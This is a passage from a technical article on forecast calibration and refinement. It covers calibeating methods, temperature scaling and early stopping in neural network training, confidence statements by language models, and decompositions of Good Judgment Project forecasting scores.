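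where t is the number of days and M is the number of different values the reference forecaster uses. The upper limit falls to zero as the record grows. The frequencies of rain don't have to settle down, and the result holds even if an opponent controls both the weather and the reference forecasts.

The proof compares the last two rows of the table. On the n-th day in a group, the best total in hindsight rises by exactly 1 − 1/n times the calibeater's loss that day, by a standard formula for updating a variance. On the third day, for example, the calibeater loses 1 and the best total rises by 2/3. The gap between the two totals therefore grows by 1/n of that day's loss, which is at most 1/n. Over n days the gap is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. Adding this up over the M groups and dividing by t gives the limit.

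We can also calculate the average result for the forecaster who says 90%, 50% and 10%, if rain is independent from day to day and has an 80%, 50% and 20% chance after those forecasts, respectively.

| Days | Reference forecaster | Calibeater | Best labels, known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.186 | 0.202 | 0.178 |
| 400 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.178 |
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.182 | 0.178 |
| 10,000 | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.178 |

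The calibeater takes more than a year to catch up because this forecaster had little calibration error to remove. Correcting a forecaster who is already nearly calibrated can make the forecasts worse for a long time.

Foster and Hart also show that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than ln t/t, even if the reference forecaster gives the same forecast every day. An opponent can choose a chance of rain at random, keep it secret, and let it rain independently each day with that chance. Every forecaster then has to learn the chance from the weather, and scores slightly worse than one who knew it from the start. A small change to the rule cuts the upper limit to a quarter of its size. After r wet days out of n, the calibeater forecasts (r + ½)/(n + 1), as if there had been one more day, half wet and half dry. When M is 1, this is essentially the best possible.

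The guarantee is useless if the reference forecaster keeps using new forecast values. Suppose the forecaster uses each value on only two days, the first dry and the second wet. The refinement error is 0.25, but a calibeater that uses plain frequencies forecasts 0% before every wet day, so its Brier score is at least 0.5.

### Calibeating with calibrated forecasts

A calibeater's own forecasts may be miscalibrated, because running frequencies keep changing and may never repeat. Someone else could then calibeat the calibeater, and so on. To prevent this, Foster and Hart combine calibeating with drawing lots. The forecaster keeps a separate record for each reference forecast and draws lots between neighbouring values within that record.

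The earlier draw between 40% and 50% shows why this works. Whether it rains or stays dry, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0018 higher than the score from announcing the past frequencies, 46% and 48%, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing the weather. When forecasts are multiples of 10%, this difference is never more than 0.0025. The past frequencies do almost as well as the best labels in hindsight, by the same argument as before. In the long run, the forecaster's calibration error is therefore at most 0.0025, and their loss exceeds the reference forecaster's refinement error by at most the same amount. A finer grid makes both bounds as small as we like.

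A forecaster can therefore be sure of calibration in the long run and still lose almost none of the reference forecaster's refinement, but this may take a very long time. With three reference forecasts and eleven possible values, there are 33 records to keep, and the limit after t days is 0.0025 + 33(ln t + 1)/t. That is 0.26 after 1,000 days, which is worse than always saying 50%, and about 0.007 after 100,000 days.

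### Other proper losses

These results are about the Brier score, and three papers from 2026 extend them to other losses. One is the latest version of *Proper Calibeating*, in which Foster and Hart use their limit on calibration error under bounded proper losses to show that guaranteed calibration carries over to all such losses. Calibeating doesn't carry over automatically, because losses such as the Brier score and the spherical loss can rank the same forecasters differently on refinement.

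The running-frequency rule nevertheless works for every Lipschitz proper loss, meaning one that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the forecast. It can fail for a bounded loss that jumps. We can illustrate Foster and Hart's example with a farmer who protects a crop whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. The reference forecaster says the same thing every day, and the weather alternates between dry and wet, starting with dry. If the first forecast is 50%, the running frequency is 50% before every dry day and lower before every wet day. The farmer is therefore wrong every day, protecting the crop when it is dry and leaving it exposed when it is wet. A farmer who did the same thing every day would have been wrong only half the time. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (2024) contains an earlier proof of the same failure, also with alternating outcomes.

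Drawing lots separately for each reference forecast fixes this. The forecasts are then calibrated both overall and within each group of days that share a reference forecast, and calibration carries over to all bounded losses.

Log loss needs separate treatment because it is unbounded. If every day with a given forecast has been wet so far, the calibeater forecasts 100%, and a single dry day then makes its loss infinite. Adding the imaginary half-wet day prevents this, and Foster and Hart prove that the error again shrinks like (ln t)/t. The same fix can fail for losses that rise much more steeply than log loss as the forecast approaches 0% or 100%. With such a loss, one wet day followed by only dry ones can keep the calibeater permanently behind its target.

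| Method | Lipschitz proper losses | All bounded proper losses | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method with guaranteed calibration on the Brier score | stays calibrated | stays calibrated | may fail |
| Running frequency | calibeats | may fail | calibeats with the imaginary day |
| Drawing lots for each reference forecast | calibeats and is calibrated | calibeats and is calibrated | needs a modified version |

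*Calibeating for General Proper Losses* (Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta, 2026) gives a single rule that covers both log loss and the Lipschitz losses. Calibration error is a form of regret, measured here against the best constant forecast for each group of days with the same reference forecast. Any method that keeps regret low therefore calibeats when applied separately to each group.

For yes-or-no events such as rain, their rule is to forecast (r + 1)/(n + 2) when r of the n past days with the same reference forecast were wet. Dawid's counting forecaster, who knew only the past frequency of rain, used the same formula. It gives calibration with hardly any refinement when applied to all days together, but it keeps an expert's refinement when applied separately to each group of days that received the same forecast from the expert.

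The rule also covers a family of losses between log loss and the Brier score, with entropies of the form

(1 − pᵅ − (1 − p)ᵅ)/(α − 1).

At α = 2 this is the entropy of the Brier score on Brier's doubled scale, and as α approaches 1 it becomes Shannon entropy in natural units. With d possible outcomes, the total regret in each group is at most of order d + d²⁻ᵅ ln t. Adding outcomes therefore slows learning much more under log loss, where the second term is d ln t, than under the Brier score, where it is ln t. The same forecasts work for all these losses, so the forecaster doesn't need to know which loss a listener cares about.

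### How fast the guarantees take hold

*Calibeating Made Simple* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) independently made the same connection with regret and also proved the converse. Together, these results show that calibeating a forecaster who uses M different forecasts is exactly as hard as solving M separate problems of learning a constant forecast. This equivalence gives the best possible rates, shown here as the average excess loss after t days, ignoring constant factors. K is the number of possible outcomes.

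| Reference | Brier score or log loss | Bounded proper losses in general |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | M ln t / t | √(MK/t) |
| The best of N forecasters | (ln N + M ln t)/t | √(ln N/t) + √(MK/t) |

After 10,000 days, for one reference forecaster with a single forecast and a yes-or-no event, the formulas give about 0.001 for the Brier score and 0.014 for bounded losses in general. Jumps like the farmer's therefore make learning much slower, even with the best method.

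To match the best of several forecasters, Chen and colleagues calibeat each one separately and then combine the results, giving more weight to those that have done well. Foster and Hart's simplest method instead keeps a record for every combination of forecasts. Five forecasters who each use eleven values have 161,051 combinations, so those records would take centuries to fill. But combinations can reveal more than a weighted average does. In DeGroot's example of two experts who say only 25% or 75%, the event always happens when they agree and never when they disagree. A record of combinations would soon show this, whereas any weighted average of 25% and 25% is still 25%, even though the event is certain.

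Chen and colleagues do find a trade-off when they require one method to both calibeat and be calibrated under the Brier score. For yes-or-no events, their method calibeats at the best possible rate, but its average calibration error shrinks only like 1/√t, ignoring logarithmic factors. Foster and Hart's method reduces calibration error faster, like 1/t^(2/3), but its calibeating excess also shrinks only at that rate. Chen and colleagues leave open whether one method can achieve the best known rate for each.

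To be calibrated, the forecaster has to round to a limited set of values and repeat them often, and rounding is a form of merging. A finer grid preserves more of the detail in the calibeater's forecasts but leaves fewer days for calibrating each value. With three outcomes, such as sun, cloud and rain, the method can make the average calibeating excess shrink like 1/t^(1−x) and the calibration error like 1/tˣ, for any x above 0 and up to ½, again ignoring logarithmic factors. At x = ½ both shrink like 1/√t. At x = ¼ the calibeating excess shrinks faster, like 1/t^(3/4), but the calibration error shrinks more slowly, like 1/t^(1/4). Both still go to zero, so the trade-off affects the speed of convergence but doesn't reduce refinement in the long run. These rates describe only what this method achieves, and a better one may exist, so they don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable.

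## Calibration and refinement while a classifier is trained

A calibeater corrects the probabilities given by a forecaster who has already sorted the days into groups. Training a classifier keeps changing both the grouping and the probabilities, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

Training starts from examples whose outcomes we know. A neural network gives each example one score per class, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, to lower the average log loss on these examples. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and training often takes hundreds of epochs. Because a network can memorise its training examples, engineers hold some cases back and calculate the loss on those, called the validation loss, after each epoch. Early stopping means keeping the network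 from the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

### Why the loss rises while the sorting improves

Once a network gives the highest probability to the right class on almost every training example, training can still lower the loss by multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1. For a yes-or-no event, doubling the scores squares the odds, so a forecast of 95% becomes 99.7%. If the event happens, log loss falls from 0.074 to 0.004 bits. But on a new case that the network gets wrong with the same confidence, log loss rises from 4.32 to 8.50 bits. Because the network makes more mistakes on new cases than on its training examples, this scaling makes it overconfident on new cases.

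*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes this in a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into the 100 categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset. Late in training, the network's log loss on new pictures got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

The next table is an invented example of a rain classifier that uses only two forecasts at any one time.

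| Epoch | Forecasts | How often the likelier outcome happens | Calibration error (bits) | Refinement error (bits) | Validation loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% or 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| 30 | 88% or 12% | 83% | 0.015 | 0.658 | 0.673 |
| 100 | 99% or 1% | 85% | 0.399 | 0.610 | 1.009 |

Early stopping keeps the model from epoch 30, although calibration was better at epoch 10 and refinement was better at epoch 100. This is typical when calibration and refinement errors reach their minimums at different times. At the minimum of a smooth loss curve, the slopes of the two errors add up to zero, so either both are flat or one is falling as fast as the other is rising.

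### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling easily repairs the overconfidence at epoch 100. It divides every score by the same number T, the temperature, before turning the scores into probabilities. In the example, a T of 2.65 changes 99% to 85% and 1% to 15%, which removes all the calibration error. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the validation cases. Anyone who knows T can reverse the division, so scaling leaves refinement error unchanged. It also never changes which class gets the highest probability.

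Guo and colleagues measured the effect with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between a network's confidence in its chosen class and how often that choice is right. They calculated it by grouping predictions into 15 bins by confidence. For one network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 parameters raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the validation cases.

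A single temperature is well suited to correcting overconfidence that grows during training. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained a network on pictures, about 40% of which were mislabeled, and found that the best temperature rose with the number of epochs. But a single temperature can't correct every fault. For example, it always leaves a yes-or-no forecast of 50% at 50%, even if the event happens 60% of the time.

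### Refine first, then calibrate

Berta and colleagues propose ignoring calibration error until training is over. After each epoch, they fit a temperature and calculate the validation loss that remains. They keep the network from the epoch where this loss is lowest and apply temperature scaling to it. In the invented example, this method selects epoch 100 and gives a loss of 0.610 bits, compared with 0.658 bits for ordinary early stopping followed by temperature scaling.

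The loss after temperature scaling estimates refinement error, since refinement error is the lowest loss that relabelling can reach. The estimate is a little high if no temperature can fix all the miscalibration. Fitting and scoring on the same validation cases lowers the estimate, but only slightly, because only one number is fitted. In their tests, five-fold cross-validation did no better. Fitting the temperature also takes little compute, since log loss is a convex function of 1/T and repeatedly halving an interval finds its minimum.

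They tested the method with two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet, on three datasets, CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained each network ten times on each dataset, for 300 epochs each time, and held back 10% of the training pictures for validation. The table gives the average log loss on new pictures after temperature scaling, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

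| Network and dataset | Stop at lowest loss | Stop at highest accuracy | Stop at lowest loss after scaling | Change from first column to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 | −4.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 | −3.2% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 | −0.8% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 | −2.4% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 | −3.4% |
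| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0% |

The gains are small, and the 95% intervals of the first and last columns fail to overlap only on CIFAR-100. Even there, some of the gain may not be refinement. Accuracy and the Brier score hardly changed, while the ECE after scaling fell from about 2.0% to 1.6%. Temperature scaling may work better on the epochs this method selects. On CIFAR-10, stopping at the lowest Brier score did almost as well without fitting any temperatures, because the Brier score is less sensitive to overconfidence.

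The second test used 196 tabular datasets, each with 1,000 to 100,000 rows. Berta and colleagues trained a simple neural network, a more advanced one called RealMLP, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that this method, called boosting, can lower the total loss while making calibration worse. For each dataset, Berta and colleagues made five random splits into training, validation and test rows, tried 30 random settings of each method, and used the same measure to choose both the setting and the stopping point.

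On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, choosing when to stop training by the loss after temperature scaling lowered the final log loss in most cases and often improved accuracy and AUC. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss, even after temperature scaling. On average, training stopped earliest when ordinary log loss was the criterion, and later when the loss after temperature scaling was used.

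On smaller datasets the results were noisy, with no clear winner. A dataset of 1,000 rows leaves 160 for validation. For a calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are all 80% or 20%, the average log loss over 160 cases has a standard error of 0.063 bits, compared with 0.020 bits over 1,600. A classifier makes many of the same mistakes from one epoch to the next, so comparing epochs is less noisy than this, but a gain of 3% is still easy to miss.

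Ranjan and colleagues had already found that choosing the epoch after such corrections works better than choosing it before. When they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on a set of conversations, choosing the epoch after the corrections made the improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 1.5 times as large. Their corrections also included averaging the weights from several epochs and combining several training runs, which can change refinement, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of temperature scaling.

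### Expertise and confidence

Berta and colleagues use a simple model to separate the two errors exactly. Suppose half of all days are wet and we take several measurements each day. The measurements are normally distributed around a list of averages μ on wet days and around −μ on dry days. To keep the algebra short, let them vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.

A linear classifier has a weight for each measurement. It multiplies each measurement by its weight and adds up the results to get a score s. It then forecasts rain with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Write w for the list of weights, |w| for its length, and w·μ for the sum of the products of weights and averages. On wet days the score has a mean of w·μ and a standard deviation of |w|. On dry days the mean is −w·μ and the standard deviation is the same. Bayes' theorem then gives the calibrated probability:

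C = σ(2(w·μ)s/|w|²).

Now define the classifier's expertise as a = 2(w·μ)/|w|. This depends only on the direction of w, since doubling all the weights doubles both w·μ and |w|. The formula becomes

C = σ(a × s/|w|).

The rescaled score s/|w| has a mean of a/2 on wet days and −a/2 on dry days, and a standard deviation of 1. The distribution of C and the refinement error therefore depend only on a, not on the length |w|.

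The length of w affects calibration because the classifier outputs σ(s), which equals C for every score only if |w| = a. Berta and colleagues call |w| the classifier's confidence, so the classifier is calibrated when its confidence equals its expertise. If the confidence is 4 and the expertise is 2, a temperature of 4/2 = 2 removes all the calibration error.

The next table works this out for μ of length 1, for which the highest possible expertise is 2.

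| Expertise | Confidence | Wrong calls | Refinement error (bits) | Calibration error (bits) | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 22.7% | 0.681 | 0 | 0.681 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 22.7% | 0.681 | 0.249 | 0.930 |
| 2 | 4 | 15.9% | 0.514 | 0.109 | 0.623 |
| 2 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.514 | 0 | 0.514 |

Lengthening w from 1.5 to 4 makes the loss much worse without changing any yes-or-no prediction. Turning w to the best direction then lowers both calibration and refinement error, because it raises expertise to 2, which is closer to the confidence of 4, though the model doesn't require the two to be equal.

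The same results hold when the measurements are correlated or have different variances, as long as the correlations and variances are the same on wet and dry days and we adjust lengths and angles to account for them. If wet and dry days are not equally common, the correction must also add a constant to the score. Real networks are more complicated than this model, but it shows why one number can correct so much of their miscalibration.

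### One penalty for two errors

Berta and colleagues study which weights a learning method will find, since the two-Gaussian model doesn't specify them. They use regularised logistic regression, which chooses w to minimise the average log loss on the training examples plus a penalty of (λ/2)|w|². A larger λ shortens w. It also changes the direction of w, because the penalty makes w depend less on chance patterns in the examples.

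They let the numbers of examples and measurements grow together in a fixed ratio. In that limit, earlier results by other researchers give the direction and length of w exactly. The λ with the lowest calibration error generally differs from the λ with the lowest refinement error. In one case, with two examples per measurement and a lowest possible error rate of 10%, choosing λ by refinement error and then rescaling w lowered the log loss by 2%. Simulations with 2,000 examples closely matched the theory. The largest reduction in log loss across the settings they tried was 25%.

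The conflict therefore appears even in a problem with a single best solution for each λ, and it doesn't require a deep network, mislabelled examples or a long training run.

The analysis also shows that either calibration error or refinement error can reach its minimum first as the penalty weakens, which is like training for longer. Calibration error does so if most measurements are about equally informative, as in the image networks. If a few good measurements are hidden among many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first, and ordinary early stopping would stop too late to minimize it.

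*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) supports this in a related model. It compares a classifier whose λ gives the lowest loss with one whose λ gives the fewest wrong answers. After temperature scaling, the two were about equally well calibrated, but the true probabilities varied less among cases with the same forecast for the second. That variance is the grouping loss for the Brier score, so choosing λ by the unscaled loss had lost some refinement.

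### Training methods that lower confidence

One can also change the training to prevent overconfidence, instead of correcting it afterwards. The best-known method is label smoothing, which mixes each correct label with a uniform distribution over all the classes (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*). With ten classes and 10% smoothing, the network's target is 91% for the correct class and 1% for each of the others.

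In theory, label smoothing need not reduce refinement. For a yes-or-no event with a true probability p, 10% smoothing makes 0.9p + 0.05 the best forecast. Different probabilities still get different forecasts, so a user could undo the smoothing. But Müller and colleagues found that smoothing also pulls examples of the same class into tight clusters in the network's learned representation, which removes information about how much an example resembles other classes. They saw no harm to accuracy or calibration, but a second network trained on the first one's outputs performed worse than it did when the first was trained without smoothing.

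Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*, report a larger loss of refinement. They trained networks with label smoothing and three other methods: an entropy penalty, which penalizes confident forecasts directly; mixup, which trains on blends of two pictures and their labels; and focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. They then used AUC to measure how well each network's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The table gives results for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

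| Training method | ECE, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-10 | ECE, ImageNet | AUC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 4.8% | 0.909 | 3.4% | 0.868 |
| Label smoothing | 3.9% | 0.760 | 5.9% | 0.851 |
| Entropy penalty | 4.3% | 0.883 | 2.0% | 0.864 |
| Mixup | 3.8% | 0.844 | 1.8% | 0.865 |
| Focal loss | 3.5% | 0.845 | 8.2% | 0.852 |

On CIFAR-10, every method improved calibration but made confidence worse at separating correct predictions from mistakes, as measured by AUC. Label smoothing made this separation much worse, even though the Brier score improved slightly. On ImageNet, AUC changed much less, and label smoothing and focal loss worsened both calibration and AUC. Singh and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains the difference. Their ordinary networks classified over 99.9% of the training examples correctly on CIFAR-10 but only 78% on ImageNet, so there was less overconfidence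 to correct on ImageNet.

The AUC they call "refinement" uses only the highest of the ten probabilities. A listener might learn more from the other nine, so this AUC isn't the refinement error of the whole forecast. Their theoretical explanation is also doubtful, because it replaces the network's accuracy with a formula for the average accuracy of sorting right answers from wrong ones at varying thresholds. For a network that is right 90% of the time and has a perfect AUC, that formula gives 59% rather than 90%.

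ECE is also an unreliable basis for choosing training methods. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. A forecaster who reports these probabilities has fewer cases in each bin, and so a larger ECE by chance, than one who says 50% every time. With 15 equally full bins, the first forecaster's ECE is typically about √15 (nearly four) times as large. A training method can therefore appear to improve calibration just by making forecasts more alike.

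*Calibrating Histopathology Image Classifiers using Label Smoothing* (2022) seems to show the opposite. It adjusted the smoothing for each tissue image to how far the annotators agreed. ECE fell by up to 6.1 percentage points and AUC rose by up to 1.7%. But the comparison used only models with a higher AUC than the ordinary network, and chose the one with the lowest ECE. The rise in AUC was therefore guaranteed, and the result shows only that some versions improved on both measures. Annotators' disagreement may also give the network information that uniform smoothing can't provide about which images are hard.

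*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends training without label smoothing and applying temperature scaling afterwards. This fits the results above, since temperature scaling can't reduce refinement, while label smoothing sometimes does.

Recalibrating after training is harder when one classifier has to serve several populations. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, study classifiers trained to keep the highest loss in any population as low as possible. For example, the same barometer reading might mean a 50% chance of rain in one town and 90% in another. If the town isn't among the classifier's inputs, the forecast that minimizes the higher of the two towns' Brier losses is 50%, which gives a loss of 0.25 in both. In the first town this is all refinement error. In the second, refinement error is only 0.09,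 but calibration error adds 0.16, and no single relabelling can calibrate the forecast in both towns.

### Language models that state their confidence

Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often roughly calibrated, because they have little chance to memorise it. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further for a particular task, often repeats examples and can make the model overconfident, though the effect depends on the training objective.

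*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models to state their confidence in an answer, using a version of the Brier score. The model gives a probability qᵢ to each confidence level i/N, such as 70%, and its loss is the sum of qᵢ(y − i/N)², where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As with the ordinary Brier score, the expected loss is lowest for an honest report, in this case one that puts all the probability on the level closest to the answer's chance of being right. The loss therefore rewards both calibration and refinement.

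*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence on general knowledge, trivia and arithmetic questions improved both its calibration and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The model also used a wider range of confidence values. The improvement carried over to medical and legal questions that were not in the training data.

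*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) also found no trade-off when a model with 8 billion weights was fine-tuned to predict which posts people would like next. ECE fell to 0.56%, while average confidence rose to 78.3% for right predictions and fell to 66.2% for wrong ones. With calibration this good, a gap of 12.1 percentage points means that the model's confidence removed only about 12% of the uncertainty about whether a prediction was right, as measured by the Brier score.

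*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a less successful attempt to train a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state a confidence that matched how consistently it answered. Its title reports a negative result and a "rescue", which the researchers had not planned in advance. The rescued version states only 5% or 95%, which sorts answers into two groups but doesn't give a calibrated probability.

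Some studies now routinely report both calibration and refinement. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUC alongside ECE because a constant confidence can have an ECE of zero. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how much ECE alone can miss. It compared models' stated confidence with the agreement among their repeated answers. ECE was 3.6% for stated confidence and 4.3% for agreement, a difference that chance could explain, but agreement had more than twice the resolution. The two confidence measures covered partly different questions, which may account for some of the gap in resolution.

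## What has been measured in human and machine forecasters

When one forecaster scores better than another, the advantage may come from calibration, resolution or both, and this can vary even within one weather record. In the Niamey rain forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues studied, calibration error accounted for about four-fifths of the gap in Brier score between the European Centre's raw ensemble and the best forecasts, which came from a statistical model of past data. Statistical correction removed most of the ensemble's calibration error, and nearly all of the remaining gap came from a difference in resolution.

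Rain forecasters answer the same question every day, but in studies of political forecasters and language models every question is different, which makes the components harder to define.

### Splitting the scores of a tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. Thousands of people took part through the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock.

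The usual decompositions don't fit such data because competitors could update their forecasts daily, some questions stayed open for a week and others for months, and the number of possible answers varied. Merkle and Hartman adapt Murphy's and Yates's decompositions to these conditions.

The tournament averaged the daily Brier scores on each question and then averaged those results across questions. With J questions, each day of a question open for n days therefore has a weight of 1/(J × n), and a day of a ten-day question counts ten times as much as a day of a hundred-day one. Merkle and Hartman use the same weights to calculate the frequencies in the decomposition, so the components add up to the tournament score, apart from rounding.

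They add "phantom" answers, which always have a forecast of 0% and never happen, so that every question has the same number of answers. If the answers have a natural order, such as ranges of a share price, they score cumulative events ("below 10", "below 20"), so a near miss gets a smaller penalty than a wide one.

The base rate is still a problem, because it makes little sense to count how often the first answer is right when "yes" to a question about a war has nothing in common with "candidate A" in an election. Merkle and Hartman shuffle the order of the answers to each question at random, which doesn't change the total score, then calculate the components and average them over many shuffles.

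They applied this method to four competing systems that each made 8,968 daily forecasts on 76 questions. The scores below use Brier's doubled scale and were calculated after rounding the forecasts to multiples of 10%. Uncertainty was 0.769.

| System | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.321 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.172 |
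| 3 | 0.334 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 0.351 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.216 |

System 2 had better calibration than System 1 and better resolution than System 4. System 1 had the worst total score but the lowest refinement error, so it would rank first if all four systems were perfectly recalibrated.

The ranking is uncertain because the 8,968 forecasts cover only 76 questions, and so only 76 outcomes. Small groups inflate both calibration error and resolution. Both rose by about 0.02 for System 2 when Merkle and Hartman rounded forecasts to multiples of 5% instead of 10%. Their 90% interval for System 2's lead over System 3 in resolution is 0.003 to 0.050, but it reflects only the shuffling of answers, not whether System 2 would also have led on another 76 questions.

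Shuffling also changes what counts as resolution. Suppose the status quo changes on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and a forecaster always gives change a 20% chance. If "yes" always means change, uncertainty is 0.16 and the forecaster has no resolution. If we shuffle the answers, the base rate becomes 50%, uncertainty rises to 0.25, and the same forecasts have a resolution of 0.09. The forecaster now gets credit for knowing that things usually stay as they are. Phantom answers add to resolution in a similar way, because every forecaster knows which answers are real. The resolutions in the table can therefore be used to compare the four systems with each other, but not with forecasters in other studies.

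### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) studied the Good Judgment Project's forecasters on yes-or-no questions open for up to 180 days, coding the answers so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Their model uses bias, information and noise instead of calibration and resolution. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low on average, information is the relevant evidence a forecaster uses, and noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

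One of their examples shows how these quantities differ from calibration and resolution. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. One forecaster sees the first toss and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Another sees the first toss and an unrelated one, which they mistake for the second, and says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise.

Satopää and colleagues calculate the same information, defined as the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, for both forecasters: 0.0625. But noise worsens the second forecaster's resolution and calibration. Two heads come up after half of that forecaster's 100% forecasts and a sixth of the 0% forecasts, so resolution is only 0.021, compared with 0.0625 for the first forecaster. The second forecaster also has a calibration error of 0.083, while the first has none.

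In the full model, each event has a hidden total Z\*, which sums up all the relevant evidence, including evidence that hasn't appeared yet. Z\* is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster perceives a different total, Z. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z\*. Information, γ, is the covariance of Z and Z\*. Noise, δ, is the rest of the variance of Z, which is γ + δ in total. The forecaster, unaware of any bias or noise, announces

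p = Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Since p always rises with Z, it contains the same evidence as Z. For a given base rate, resolution therefore depends only on the squared correlation between Z and Z\*, which is

γ²/(γ + δ).

Information raises resolution and noise lowers it. Bias has no effect on resolution and only makes calibration worse.

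The model can separate noise from a lack of information only by assuming that forecasters don't know about their own noise. Satopää and colleagues point out that if forecasters knew about their noise and bias and corrected for them, they would look exactly like unbiased, noise-free forecasters with less information. The model also treats overconfidence as noise, so training that only made people's forecasts less extreme could appear to have reduced noise.

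The project randomly assigned people to receive a probability tutorial or not, and to work alone or in teams. Each year it put the best 2% of forecasters, called superforecasters, into their own teams for the next year. The next table compares forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. The last three columns give the model's estimates of how much each change reduced the comparison group's expected Brier score.

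| Comparison | Questions | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for individuals | 191 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training for teams | 87 | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 87 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 191 | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 140 | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
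| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 140 | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The effect of reducing noise depends on how much bias and information a forecaster has, so Satopää and colleagues average the contributions over all six orders in which noise, bias and information could change. Noise reduction contributes most in every row. They conclude that superforecasters' advantage comes more from avoiding random error than from reading the news with unusual insight, the explanation earlier accounts had emphasised. Selection also contributes to that advantage, since the project chose superforecasters for their past scores.

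We can't tell from this whether superforecasters are better mainly in calibration or in resolution, because noise affects both. But we can calculate both components from the model's average estimates.

| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (γ) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (δ) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| γ²/(γ + δ) | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Resolution in the model | 0.006 | 0.037 |
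| Calibration error in the model | 0.091 | 0.007 |
| Brier score in the model | 0.245 | 0.130 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

In the model, about a quarter of the superforecasters' advantage comes from better resolution and the rest from better calibration. Their resolution is higher partly because their forecasts are less noisy. If the untrained individuals' forecasts had no noise but the same information, their resolution would rise from 0.006 to 0.028.

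The model matches the gap between the two groups well, but its Brier scores are about 0.05 too high for both. It also seems to underestimate the superforecasters' resolution. The base rate was about 20%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.16. Refinement error can't exceed the actual Brier score of 0.08, so their resolution must have been at least about 0.08, more than twice the model's figure. Resolution may well explain more than a quarter of their advantage.

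### What averaging does

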